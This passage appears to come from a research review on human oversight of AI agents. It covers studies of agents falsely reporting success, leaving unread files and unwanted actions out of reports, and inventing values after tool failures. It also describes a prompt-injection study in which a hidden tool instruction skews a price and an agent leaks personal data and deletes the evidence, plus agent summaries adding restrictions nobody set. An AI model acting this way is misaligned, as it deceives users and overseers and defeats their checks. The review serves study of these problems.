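The rates also vary a lot between models and settings. In tau2-bench, the share of failures in which the agent falsely claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. It was between 45% and 48% for the airline and the shop but only 3% for the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that such checking may discourage false claims, but only one setting allowed it, and that setting also differed from the others in other ways.

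### Incomplete work that looks complete

Smyth and colleagues found that agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of their 1,140 runs. In 80% of these incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

An agent can mislead users by leaving something out of a report, and checking each sentence for errors would not reveal the omission. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a full review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but in another 66% it didn't mention the files it hadn't read.

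Across all the models, at least 63% of the reports that mentioned no unread files came after an incomplete review. This is much worse than the desktop agent's results, but the tasks were unusual. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of interconnected files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work. All the files could fit within each model's memory for a single session, so lack of space doesn't explain why agents skipped some.

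The researchers had also planted defects in the files, and they checked whether each one appeared in the agent's report:

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 32% |
| The agent left files unread and did not mention it | 42% |
| The agent left files unread and claimed a full review | 58% |
| The agent left files unread and admitted it | 77% |

Agents that admitted they had not reviewed every file missed the most defects, but their users could then check the remaining files. False claims of a complete review took away users' reason to look for missed defects, though the claims did not themselves cause agents to miss them.

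A false report can also be partly true. In one of the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but it was still running the old version without the fix. In another session, the agent correctly reported that it had created four new to-do items, but said the list had 14 items when it had 10. A user who confirms that the service is running, or that the new items exist, may then trust the whole report.

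Yang and colleagues also collected a separate set of 339 false or unsupported claims and classed 235 of them (69.3%) as overstated success. In every case, a user had challenged the agent's report and the agent had admitted the problem. The 69.3% is therefore a share of the mistakes that users caught, and doesn't show how often agents overstate their success. The set leaves out false claims that nobody caught, which may differ in kind.

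### What agents leave out of their reports

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' reports with event logs from 5,115 coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, agents referred to only 9.4% of their actions.

Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that covered every action would be as long as the log. But these omissions make the report an unreliable way to detect overreach. If an agent deletes a file without being asked, the deletion is probably among the nine in ten actions that its report leaves out.

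The researchers also asked a language model to work out from each report what types of action the agent had taken. Its answers averaged 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the log. The researchers did not test human readers, who might do better or worse.

Users can't tell from how short a report is that something went wrong. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions.

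Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then asked whether agents describe what they did or what they had planned to do. They reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of action types such as "read", "write" and "execute". For each report, they calculated the share of its sequence that appeared in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appeared in the same order in the log. A positive result means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

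For example, suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the program. It reads and edits the file but never runs the program, then reports doing all three. All three reported steps are in the plan, but only two are in the log, so the result is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33.

Across 2,327 sessions, reports generally matched the agent's plan no more closely than they matched the log (the median difference was zero). But the difference tended to shift toward the plan as agents departed further from it (a rank correlation of 0.55). Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because if every planned step appears in the log in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, and the difference cannot be positive. The median did become positive when agents strayed far from their plans, which is more informative than the correlation.

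This matters most for people who approved the plan beforehand, because a report that resembles the plan will look like confirmation that the agent carried it out. The measure covers only types of action, though, so it doesn't show how many of these reports contained a false statement.

### Why agents report success after a failure

Agents sometimes report success after writing in their reasoning that something is wrong. In 59 of the desktop agent's 71 failed runs, its reasoning text contained phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles". In one run, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then marked the task as done. Of the 64 false success claims, 61 mentioned no obstacle. In a similar case in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), an agent entering an expense claim noticed that a bill had the wrong date and planned to correct it. It later claimed success, but the task failed the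 final check.

People who read the trace could find these doubts, but they would need to know which ones matter. Similar phrases appeared in 45% of the desktop agent's successful runs, because agents often run into problems and then solve them. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception by the agent.

In other cases, the agent gets no clear sign that it has failed. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked a model for facts that it could get only from a tool, such as a bank balance. The tool always returned something unusable. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if the model presented a value without any warning or gave a false reason for refusing.

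The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and 688 questions. Under instructions like those a company might give an agent, 14.1% of the model's answers were dishonest. The rate was 0% when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% when the tool reported "ok" with the value blacked out and the model had to recognise the failure itself.

Telling the model to state whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. This worked for single questions whose answer depended on one tool. In a long task, an agent may retrieve every value correctly and still leave half the work undone, so a status for each retrieval wouldn't show whether the task was complete.

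Training may also encourage false reports. The person or program grading an agent's work can often see the report more easily than the work, so they may reward a convincing account of a task the agent never finished. Smyth and colleagues consider this a possible explanation for their results, though their experiment did not test it. They note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model.

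### How often people notice

The experiment by Li and colleagues shows what people do when an agent that an attacker has secretly compromised confidently presents a bad result. In the travel task, an instruction hidden in the description of a ride-booking tool led the agent to add $10 to the price of a competing service, so the user received a well-reasoned comparison with one false price. In the email task, the agent sent personal information to the attacker, then deleted both the attacker's request and its own reply from the mailbox.

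The noticing rates given earlier for Li and colleagues, 8.6% with an opening notice and 25.0% with an interrupting alert, are probably shares of task attempts rather than of people. Each participant did three of the nine tasks, so if 60 people received the alert, about 20 did each task. The published rates for single tasks, such as 15%, 40% and 50%, match whole numbers out of 20. This reading would also explain why the paper elsewhere counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack.

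Even on this reading, people in every group missed at least three quarters of the attacks. Every group received some warning, but the notice at the start was close to no warning, since only 24% of the people who received it remembered seeing it.

The benefit of the stronger warnings is harder to judge because every task contained an attack, so a warning could have raised the rate just by making people doubt everything. The share of correct descriptions of the attack is better evidence, and it appears to have risen from 2.7% with the opening notice to 17.2% with the alert, although the paper labels these two figures inconsistently.

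Participants who were confident in their own abilities did not notice attacks more often. About three quarters of participants were confident that they could spot problems with AI, but those with high confidence noticed attacks 8.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the rest. Knowing that a task was risky did not help much either. Participants rated the consequences of the medical task as the most severe, at 4.3 out of 5, but noticed its attack only 7.3% of the time.

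Noticing was more common among people who had little trust in the agent's answer during the task (23%, compared with 7% of the others). Their low trust may have been a result of noticing rather than a cause, since someone who sees a strange result will trust the agent less.

Li and colleagues also argue that technical experts are more vulnerable because they trust the agent's methods. With the opening notice, experts noticed 6.8% of attacks and other participants noticed 9.6%. With 69 people in one group and 114 in the other, this gap is too small to support the claim.

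These results don't measure how often people notice ordinary false reports of success. Li and colleagues designed their attacks to be hard to see, and most of the attacks changed the content of an answer. A customer who is wrongly told about a refund can check their bank account, but they would need a reason to check, and most of Li and colleagues' participants didn't find a reason to do so.

### When explanations help people reject wrong answers

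An agent could give reasons for reporting that the task is complete, but this might not help. Hossain and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for the view that explanations can lead people to rely too much on AI unless the explanations make its answer easier to check.

The more recent experiments described earlier mostly fit this view. Written explanations made no reliable difference in Warren and colleagues' study, but highlighted evidence improved people's judgements in the PageGuide study. Highlights save users the work of finding the evidence, whereas a written explanation gives them more of the AI's account to believe or doubt. Easier checking doesn't always improve accuracy, though. The redesigned trace that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested mainly made people more confident.

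The alert in Li and colleagues' study likewise helped most where the output was easy to check. The cover letter and email tasks fit the pattern already seen for web search and travel:

| Task | Attacks noticed with the opening notice | Attacks noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Travel | 7.9% | 15% |

In the cover letter, the attack replaced "University" with "Universität", which anyone can see by rereading it. The alert percentages probably come from about 20 attempts per task, and the tasks differed in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

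Final reports would be easier to check if they put the evidence next to the claim. Yang and colleagues propose that an agent should state which version its claim applies to, the conditions under which it checked, which record supports the claim, and what it has not yet verified. In the "deployed and healthy" case, the user would then have seen that the health check applied to the older version. The researchers have not tested whether such reports would change people's decisions.

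Evidence may also be wasted on someone who asks the wrong question. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested this with AI models that checked other agents' answers. The researchers selected 46 false answers and had two models judge each one:

| Question to the model | Shown only the tool's output | Also shown the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | Accepted 96% | Accepted 61% |
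| Is the answer correct? | Accepted 98% | Accepted 0% |

It was not enough to have the facts alone, or only to ask whether the task was done. People may behave differently, but they could easily make the same mistake of asking whether the agent's report fits the evidence it gives instead of whether the task is done.

Another way to make checking take less work is to have software choose which reports a person should review. Advani trained a simple classifier on the wording of tau2-bench runs. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and about half of its flags were false alarms. The best AI judge caught only 13% when it flagged the same share of runs. The classifier was much less accurate when trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse, so a company would probably have to train one on examples from its own work.

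### Does confident wording make false reports more convincing?

A fluent, confident report seems likely to fool more people than a hesitant one. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), a review, points out that an agent can sound confident and warm without being competent, and that users may rely on confidently expressed errors. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier research in which assertive wording made a model's answers to questions seem more factual to human raters. That research did not cover a model's reports on its own actions.

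In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 802 readers played a game in which they could entrust up to 20 pence to the author of a paragraph. On average, they entrusted 1.56 pence more to authors who had used AI assistance. The difference was only 0.58 pence when the AI had changed little about how the author came across. This suggests that better prose may not raise trust much unless it also changes what readers believe about the writer. The readers were judging a person's trustworthiness, which is quite different from judging whether an agent finished a task.

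People may not realise that a summary has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants were often influenced by AI summaries they had marked as unhelpful. Warning such people to be sceptical might do little, because they already believe they are being sceptical.

The evidence is more direct for AI models that read reports. Advani found that AI judges rated runs with confident closing language as more complete than runs in which the agent reported a problem, regardless of the actual outcome. The same weakness affected Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, in which a model checked 99 of the agents' claims against the logs and accepted 66 as supported, while a human coder accepted only 36. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate of how many claims were unsupported.

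*Who Verifies the Tools?* varied the wording of a tool's output while keeping the false answer the same. For three types of problem, including incomplete results, AI checkers accepted the false answer in all 90 tests with misleading wording and in none of the 90 with clear wording. However, clear wording can also reveal the limits of a result, so the checkers may have been responding to better information rather than to style.

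*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined summaries that agents had written for other agents to continue from. Some contained restrictions that nobody had set, and the researchers tested whether rewriting those restrictions in neutral language changed how often the next agent asked for confirmation. It asked in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 of 148 with the neutral one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.58).

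The claim that polished wording causes people to accept false reports from agents is an inference from related research. To test it directly, researchers could write two reports on the same failed run, with the same facts and the same false claim, one worded plainly and one polished. They would also need reports on successful runs to measure false alarms.

Yang and colleagues propose scoring agents with three reports on the same piece of work, one overstated, one accurate and one that hedges too much. Researchers could start by showing these reports to people and asking whether the task was finished. The third report matters because an agent can avoid false claims by committing to nothing, and its user would then have to check everything again.

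## Passing tests and silent defects in an agent's work

A user who doubts an agent's final report can look at test results instead. In programming, a test runs the code on an example and compares the output with the correct answer. If an agent wrote a program that totals a customer's bill, a test might enter charges of $20 and $30 and check that the program returns $50.

A passing test shows only that the code works on the example tested. The code may still contain a silent defect, a fault that produces no visible sign of failure.

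### How much a passing test shows

Coding agents often write and run their own tests before they report success. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend programs in stages, compared the results with those of tests hidden from the agents. The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests. Across all stages, 50.4% passed the hidden tests, so a pass on the agents' own tests was very weak evidence that the code was right. In 18.1% of the hidden-test failures, the tests could not run at all, often because the code's interface did not match the one they were written for, so the failure rate may overstate the problem.

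One reason passing tests can miss defects is that agents often test the wrong thing. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes an agent that has to fix how a program formats dates for different countries. The agent changes the code and tests that the output is text. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the change.

Xu and Wu examined 643 attempts by an agent to repair software and reran the agent's checks on the original, faulty code. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% gave no evidence about whether the agent had fixed the fault. In 23.8% of the attempts where the agent received no extra feedback, it submitted its work with no better evidence than such checks.

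Programmers seem to know that code can pass its tests and still be wrong. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. They also said they relied less on test coverage and more on reasoning through critical cases themselves. These self-reports may differ from what they do when an agent gives them finished code.

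### An experiment with hidden defects

Dissanayake and colleagues began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI. One described asking an agent to build something, trying a few functions and moving on without reading the code. Some had deliberately stopped checking because the task was unimportant or the AI had been doing well. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped, for example when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

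The researchers then watched 36 people with at least basic programming skills work through six short tasks each. For each task, they read the requirements for one small feature, asked an agent to write it, and ran a set of ready-made checks. They could also read or edit the code, try their own examples, and question the agent. They could hand in the work only once the checks passed, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.

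The agent's first version was one of three kinds, and each participant got each kind twice:

- Correct code, which passed the checks.
- Code with a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but still passed the checks.
- Visibly failing code, which failed the checks and came with a comment exposing the problem.

Only the silent defects show whether people notice faults unprompted, because participants had to deal with visible failures before they could continue. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). If we treat the cases as independent, the plausible range is about 29% to 51%. The researchers do not report how often people wrongly objected to correct code, so we can't calculate d′.

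### Where checking failed

In one task, the program had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored the refunds as well. With invented amounts, the results would look like this:

| Example entered | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge | $50 | $50 |
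| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

Rerunning the first example would only repeat a correct result. The second is a more careful check because it tests a special case from the requirements, but it doesn't reveal the defect either. To find the defect, a participant had to test a refund or spot the mistake in the code. Asking the agent to "check" its work without mentioning refunds might not help.

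Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 cases got:

| Stage | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the ready-made checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from this evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check of this kind, at least one of them by inspecting and editing the code.

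Most of the 43 remaining defects survived because participants did not check for the relevant risk. In six cases they relied on the ready-made checks alone, in 23 they did only generic checking, such as rerunning the supplied example, and in five they tested a plausible but unrelated risk. In another five cases, participants' tests exposed the defect but they did not realise it, and in the last four, they recognised the defect but it remained. Once people checked a relevant risk, they got through each later stage nearly nine times out of ten.

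This suggests that telling people to check more would achieve little, since they already did some extra checking in 92% of cases. Showing them which requirements no test has covered might help more. Dissanayake and colleagues propose highlighting these requirements but have not tried it. One participant noticed unaided that the supplied example did not test whether the program ignored capital letters, then tested that requirement and found that the program failed it.

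Assigning the stages took some judgement, and two researchers agreed on 75% of the sample they both classified. Silent reading also leaves little trace in a log, so some people whose checking looked generic may have studied the code closely and still missed the defect.

### Some defects were much easier to catch

The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (1 to 5) | Mean time |
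|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 min |
| Class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 min |
| Waiting list | Kept the first request listed for each person, not the earliest one made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 min |
| Equipment | Kept the first reading listed for each machine, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 min |
| Attendance | Dropped people from some classes if they attended several | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 min |
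| Room timetable | Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 min |

Most people know that a refund should reduce a bill, so this is a natural thing to test. To find the timetable defect, a participant had to try two classes where one starts at the exact minute the other ends. With about 12 people per task, each rate is very uncertain (roughly 0% to 38% for the timetable and 43% to 95% for billing), but the two ranges don't overlap.

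The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants might have caught most silent defects if all of them had been like the billing one, and almost none if all had been like the timetable one. Every task was also a single short function. A large project has many more places to look, although developers may know their own project better than these participants knew the tasks. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth much effort.

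### Confidence in faulty work

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained (79%), they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first three tasks, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the last three).

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. These averaged 4.14 when participants caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But a higher rating from one person than from another did not mean that the first had checked more, so a team could not use the ratings to decide whose work to review again.

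A larger experiment found similar overconfidence when people judged the checks themselves. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, half of which were wrong. Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0% of the wrong ones as wrong. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or not.

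Counting each rejection of a correct assertion as a false alarm gives a d′ (sensitivity) of about 0.6 and a c (response bias) of about 0.3. Participants were only slightly able to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, and they leaned towards accepting both.

Accuracy differed most for a function that finds the values two lists have in common. Of the participants who saw its correct assertion, 92% recognised it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the wrong one realised it was wrong. The wrong assertion rejected some correct results when a value appeared twice in the first list. As with the refund, people needed to think of one particular example to notice the error.

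Written explanations of the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation (4.25 compared with 3.99). The assertions and explanations came from old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to notice.

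People's confidence in their evaluation of AI-generated code may come from something other than the checks they do. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 accounts in which researchers described a time they had used AI for programming. About half (52.8%) mentioned running the code, and 2.8% mentioned a suite of tests. The researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably associated with the checks they described. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and their own ability to do the task.

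### Time spent and programming skill

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Slower checking may catch more defects, but finding a defect could also make the task longer, because the participant then has to work out the cause, correct the code and test it again instead of handing in the work immediately.

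The differences between tasks also suggest that more time does not always lead to more detection. Participants caught the billing defect most often, even though they finished that task fastest. They spent well over eight minutes on the timetable and almost always missed its defect.

In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, participants only had to judge each assertion, so their times don't include repair. They took an average of 123 seconds when they rejected a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. For correct assertions, right and wrong answers took nearly the same time. This is better evidence that detection takes effort, but participants may still have spent some of the extra time after they became suspicious. When 10 other programmers thought aloud, they mostly used counterexamples to confirm a doubt they already had.

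Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, gave 55 students an AI tool that occasionally suggested a deliberately wrong line of code, such as one that counted down when the program needed to count up. Students who looked at suggestions for longer accepted somewhat fewer wrong ones (a correlation of −0.26), but with 55 students this could be chance. Accepting suggestions with a single keypress correlated much more strongly with accepting wrong ones (0.73), partly because a student who accepts nearly every suggestion will also accept nearly every wrong one.

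Researchers could test whether slowing down helps by randomly requiring some participants to spend a minimum time checking before they submit their work. They could also record when each participant first recognises the defect, so that repair time doesn't count.

Programming skill seemed to help participants fix silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience or skill in the programming language improved accuracy, perhaps because their task depended more on careful logic than on knowing what usually goes wrong in a program.

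In a study of 36 people, experience with AI agents had no detectable effect on how many silent defects they fixed. A study of this size would usually detect only a fairly strong correlation, of about 0.45 or more, so experience could still have a smaller benefit.

### What changed after feedback or a visible failure

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 10 of 36 (27.8%) to 18 of 35 (51.4%).

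Participants did some extra checking in about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, so they did not check more often after the feedback. They improved most clearly at recognising defects. When they had produced evidence of a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. They also seemed to choose more relevant checks, though that change could be due to chance.

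The feedback may have caused the improvement, but participants had also practised with the interface and had more reason to expect hidden faults. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. A comparison group that received no feedback would have helped separate these explanations. Average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

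Visible failures had no clear effect overall on how often participants fixed silent defects. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. The comparison is imperfect because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure.

The researchers then looked at what happened between the two tasks:

| Order of tasks | Silent defects fixed | Participants |
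|---|---|---|
| Silent defect immediately after the visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) | 12 |
| One correct task in between | 1 of 11 (9%) | 6 |

These results suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people more alert and that a single success relaxes them again. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after adjustment for task difficulty. But the second group had only six people, and the two rows add up to 13 fixed defects, while the 40% figure implies 14.

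Fading alertness also doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the rate should then have returned to about the 39% seen before a visible failure, not fallen to 9%. The correct task might have made people trust the agent more than they did at the start. Chance is at least as plausible, because the uncertainty range around 1 in 11 reaches about 41%, and the 50% rate immediately after a failure is not far above 39%. Short-lived alertness is worth testing with more people, but the evidence is too weak for designers to rely on it yet.

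### Silent errors in data analysis

Data analysis has the same problem, because a calculation can run without an error message and still answer the wrong question. *Fail Loudly* (2026) describes an agent that lost a year of data when it combined two tables. Across 1,054 tasks, an agent that repeatedly checked its own work produced silent errors in 405 (38%). A system that compared each operation with recorded evidence about the data reduced this to 289.

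People who can't read the code have to judge a description of the analysis instead. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked 10 marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in analyses written by an AI model. Every task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the best performers received a bonus. Participants still missed serious flaws, including some that required no technical knowledge. In one task, five of the 10 noticed that the AI had tested only $1,000 when it had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200.

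Participants flagged errors in the description more often than omissions, as Park and colleagues found with AI reasoning. Most did not notice that an analysis of sales peaks ignored the time of year, although seasonal demand is basic marketing knowledge.

In a second survey, Virk and Liu divided the AI's description into separate steps, and eight of nine people noticed the pricing flaw. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only four of nine noticed it. These groups are too small to show that the layout caused the difference. However, participants found many of the alternatives too technical to evaluate, and the extra text may have distracted them from a simple mistake.

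## Long trajectories, repetition and declining attention

Most of the experiments described so far used short tasks. Yan's simulated day had 18 actions, and participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues checked one small function at a time. An agent can run for hundreds of steps, and people may miss more unwanted actions in runs that long, for several unrelated reasons.

### Four meanings of length

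A long run gives the user more to read. Someone who sets aside five minutes to review a run has 15 seconds per step if the agent took 20 steps, but only 1.5 seconds if it took 200. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 16.3 seconds even with the bare prompt. At that pace, 200 steps would take about 54 minutes. Skipping irrelevant steps helps, but not enough to fit the review into five minutes. About a quarter of the steps in the HANSEL study mattered for checking the answer. If the same share of a 200-step run mattered, a reader who already knew which 50 steps to open would have six seconds for each.

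A person watching an agent live may also become less attentive after half an hour, even if the agent takes only one step a minute.

Repeated decisions can make people less attentive much faster than that. Someone who answers 100 prompts in 20 minutes has had 100 chances to learn that "Allow" is nearly always the right answer.

In a longer run, more steps can also separate a mistake from its first visible sign. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can keep a faulty result and reuse it, so that one error influences several later events. Even a well-rested reader could therefore struggle to find the original mistake.

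Declining attention is difficult to measure because longer runs also contain more unwanted actions. Suppose 1% of steps are unwanted and a reviewer catches half of them regardless of run length. The reviewer would miss at least one in about 10% of 20-step runs and 63% of 200-step runs. Researchers who counted only the runs with a missed action could mistake this increase for fatigue.

Many deployed agents don't yet run this long on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened.

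### The vigilance decrement

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long airborne radar operators could keep watch. In his test, as Shalev describes it in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step every second, and reported when it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, about 1% of its movements.

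Participants missed many more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of research, includes results from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

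The effect also occurs with newer equipment. In *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement* (Martin, Whittaker and Johnston, 2022), 28 students watched four rotating patterns for half an hour and had to press a key whenever one fell out of step. This happened six times a minute, far more often than in Mackworth's test, but performance still declined.

Detections can decline for at least three reasons. People may become worse at telling a signal from its background, which lowers d′ (sensitivity). They may become more reluctant to report a signal, which raises c (the criterion). Or they may stop looking for a while, which researchers call a lapse.

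Researchers have disagreed about these causes since the 1960s. Early reviewers mostly attributed the decline to the criterion. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity usually fell as well. The average fall was 0.73 and the median 0.55, in units of each study's random variation, which don't convert into a fixed number of missed signals.

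Some of that fall may be an artefact, as Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016. Suppose a reviewer with a constant d′ of 3 judges 100 good and 100 bad items in each half of a session, while c rises from 1 to 1.5. The reviewer catches about 69 bad items in the first half and 50 in the second. The expected number of false alarms is below one in each half, so researchers may well observe none. Detections then fall while observed false alarms stay the same, and the standard formula gives a d′ about 0.5 lower in the second half.

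Studies using newer methods have reached different conclusions. McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied signal strength and found evidence for all three causes. When other researchers applied the same method to a large existing dataset, they found that lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity.

### Tired, bored or adjusting to experience?

According to resource theory, watching for rare events is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019), a study of people supervising several drones, describes resource theory as the leading account of sustained attention. Underload theories propose instead that the task demands too little and the mind wanders.

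Another possible explanation is that people start out expecting many signals and report too many, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported this as a major reason for the shift in criterion.

*The vigilance decrement* concludes that each explanation is partly true but none covers every situation. The distinction matters for people reviewing agents' actions because each explanation suggests a different remedy. A rest should help a tired reviewer, while a bored one might do better with a more active task. A reviewer who has correctly learned that the agent rarely fails may keep approving nearly everything even when neither tired nor bored.

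### Complacency when automation usually works

Mackworth's participants had to find every signal themselves, whereas an agent's user supervises a system that is usually right. Aviation research is closer to this situation. It describes automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it seems to be working well.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested 24 adults using a simulated cockpit. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, and participants had to catch the ones the software missed.

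The software's reliability stayed constant for half of the participants, at either 14 or 9 malfunctions corrected per block, and alternated between those two levels for the rest. The alternating group soon caught more than 80% of the software's failures. The constant group's detection rate stayed low, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant in every block after the first.

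People's watchfulness did not differ significantly between constant software that missed two malfunctions per block and constant software that missed seven. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that consistent performance led people to form an early opinion of the software and stop revising it. The subgroups were small, however, with about six people at each constant level.

In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without fixing the gauges. The constant group improved but never caught up.

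A fuller publication, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), reports two experiments with 40 people. Complacency appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. Complacency in these sessions therefore depended on having other work to do, which is a concern for people who start an agent so that they can do something else.

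Users of coding agents describe something similar. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues examined the AI's work at first, then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed developers for six months and found that some became less cautious, but others reported that checking was a growing burden.

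### How much of this applies to agents?

None of the agent experiments described so far kept the task the same and varied only the time on watch or the length of the trajectory. The nearest result is from Hossain and colleagues, where people with the event log approved 20 of 60 violations in 12-step workflows and 19 of 60 in the others. That gives no sign of a length effect, but 12 steps is short and each person made only 12 decisions. The claim that people supervising agents suffer a vigilance decrement therefore rests on analogy, and the analogy is better for some displays than for others:

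| | Does the evidence disappear? | Who sets the pace? |
|---|---|---|
| Mackworth's clock | Yes, within a second | The machine |
| Live view of an agent | Often, when the page changes | The agent |
| Confirmation prompt | Not until the user answers | The agent chooses when to ask, and the user how long to take |
| Step list after a run | No | The user |

In 1971, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from the studies available then that detection does not decline when signals stay visible. Someone who looks away from a live view for ten seconds may miss a changed delivery address for good, but someone reading a step list can go back to it. A tired reader may still skip the step or fail to understand it, which is different from the decline in detecting brief signals that Mackworth measured.

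Agent review also involves reading and reasoning. The observer in a vigilance task knows exactly what the target looks like, whereas an agent's user may need to work out why a payment is wrong. Some vigilance tasks are somewhat similar, because people must compare each item with a standard held in memory. Several reviews found that sensitivity was more likely to fall in these tasks, particularly when items came quickly, although the pattern differed for letters and numbers. Keeping the user's original request on the screen beside each step might therefore help, because the user wouldn't have to remember it, but this is a guess from experiments on lights and tones.

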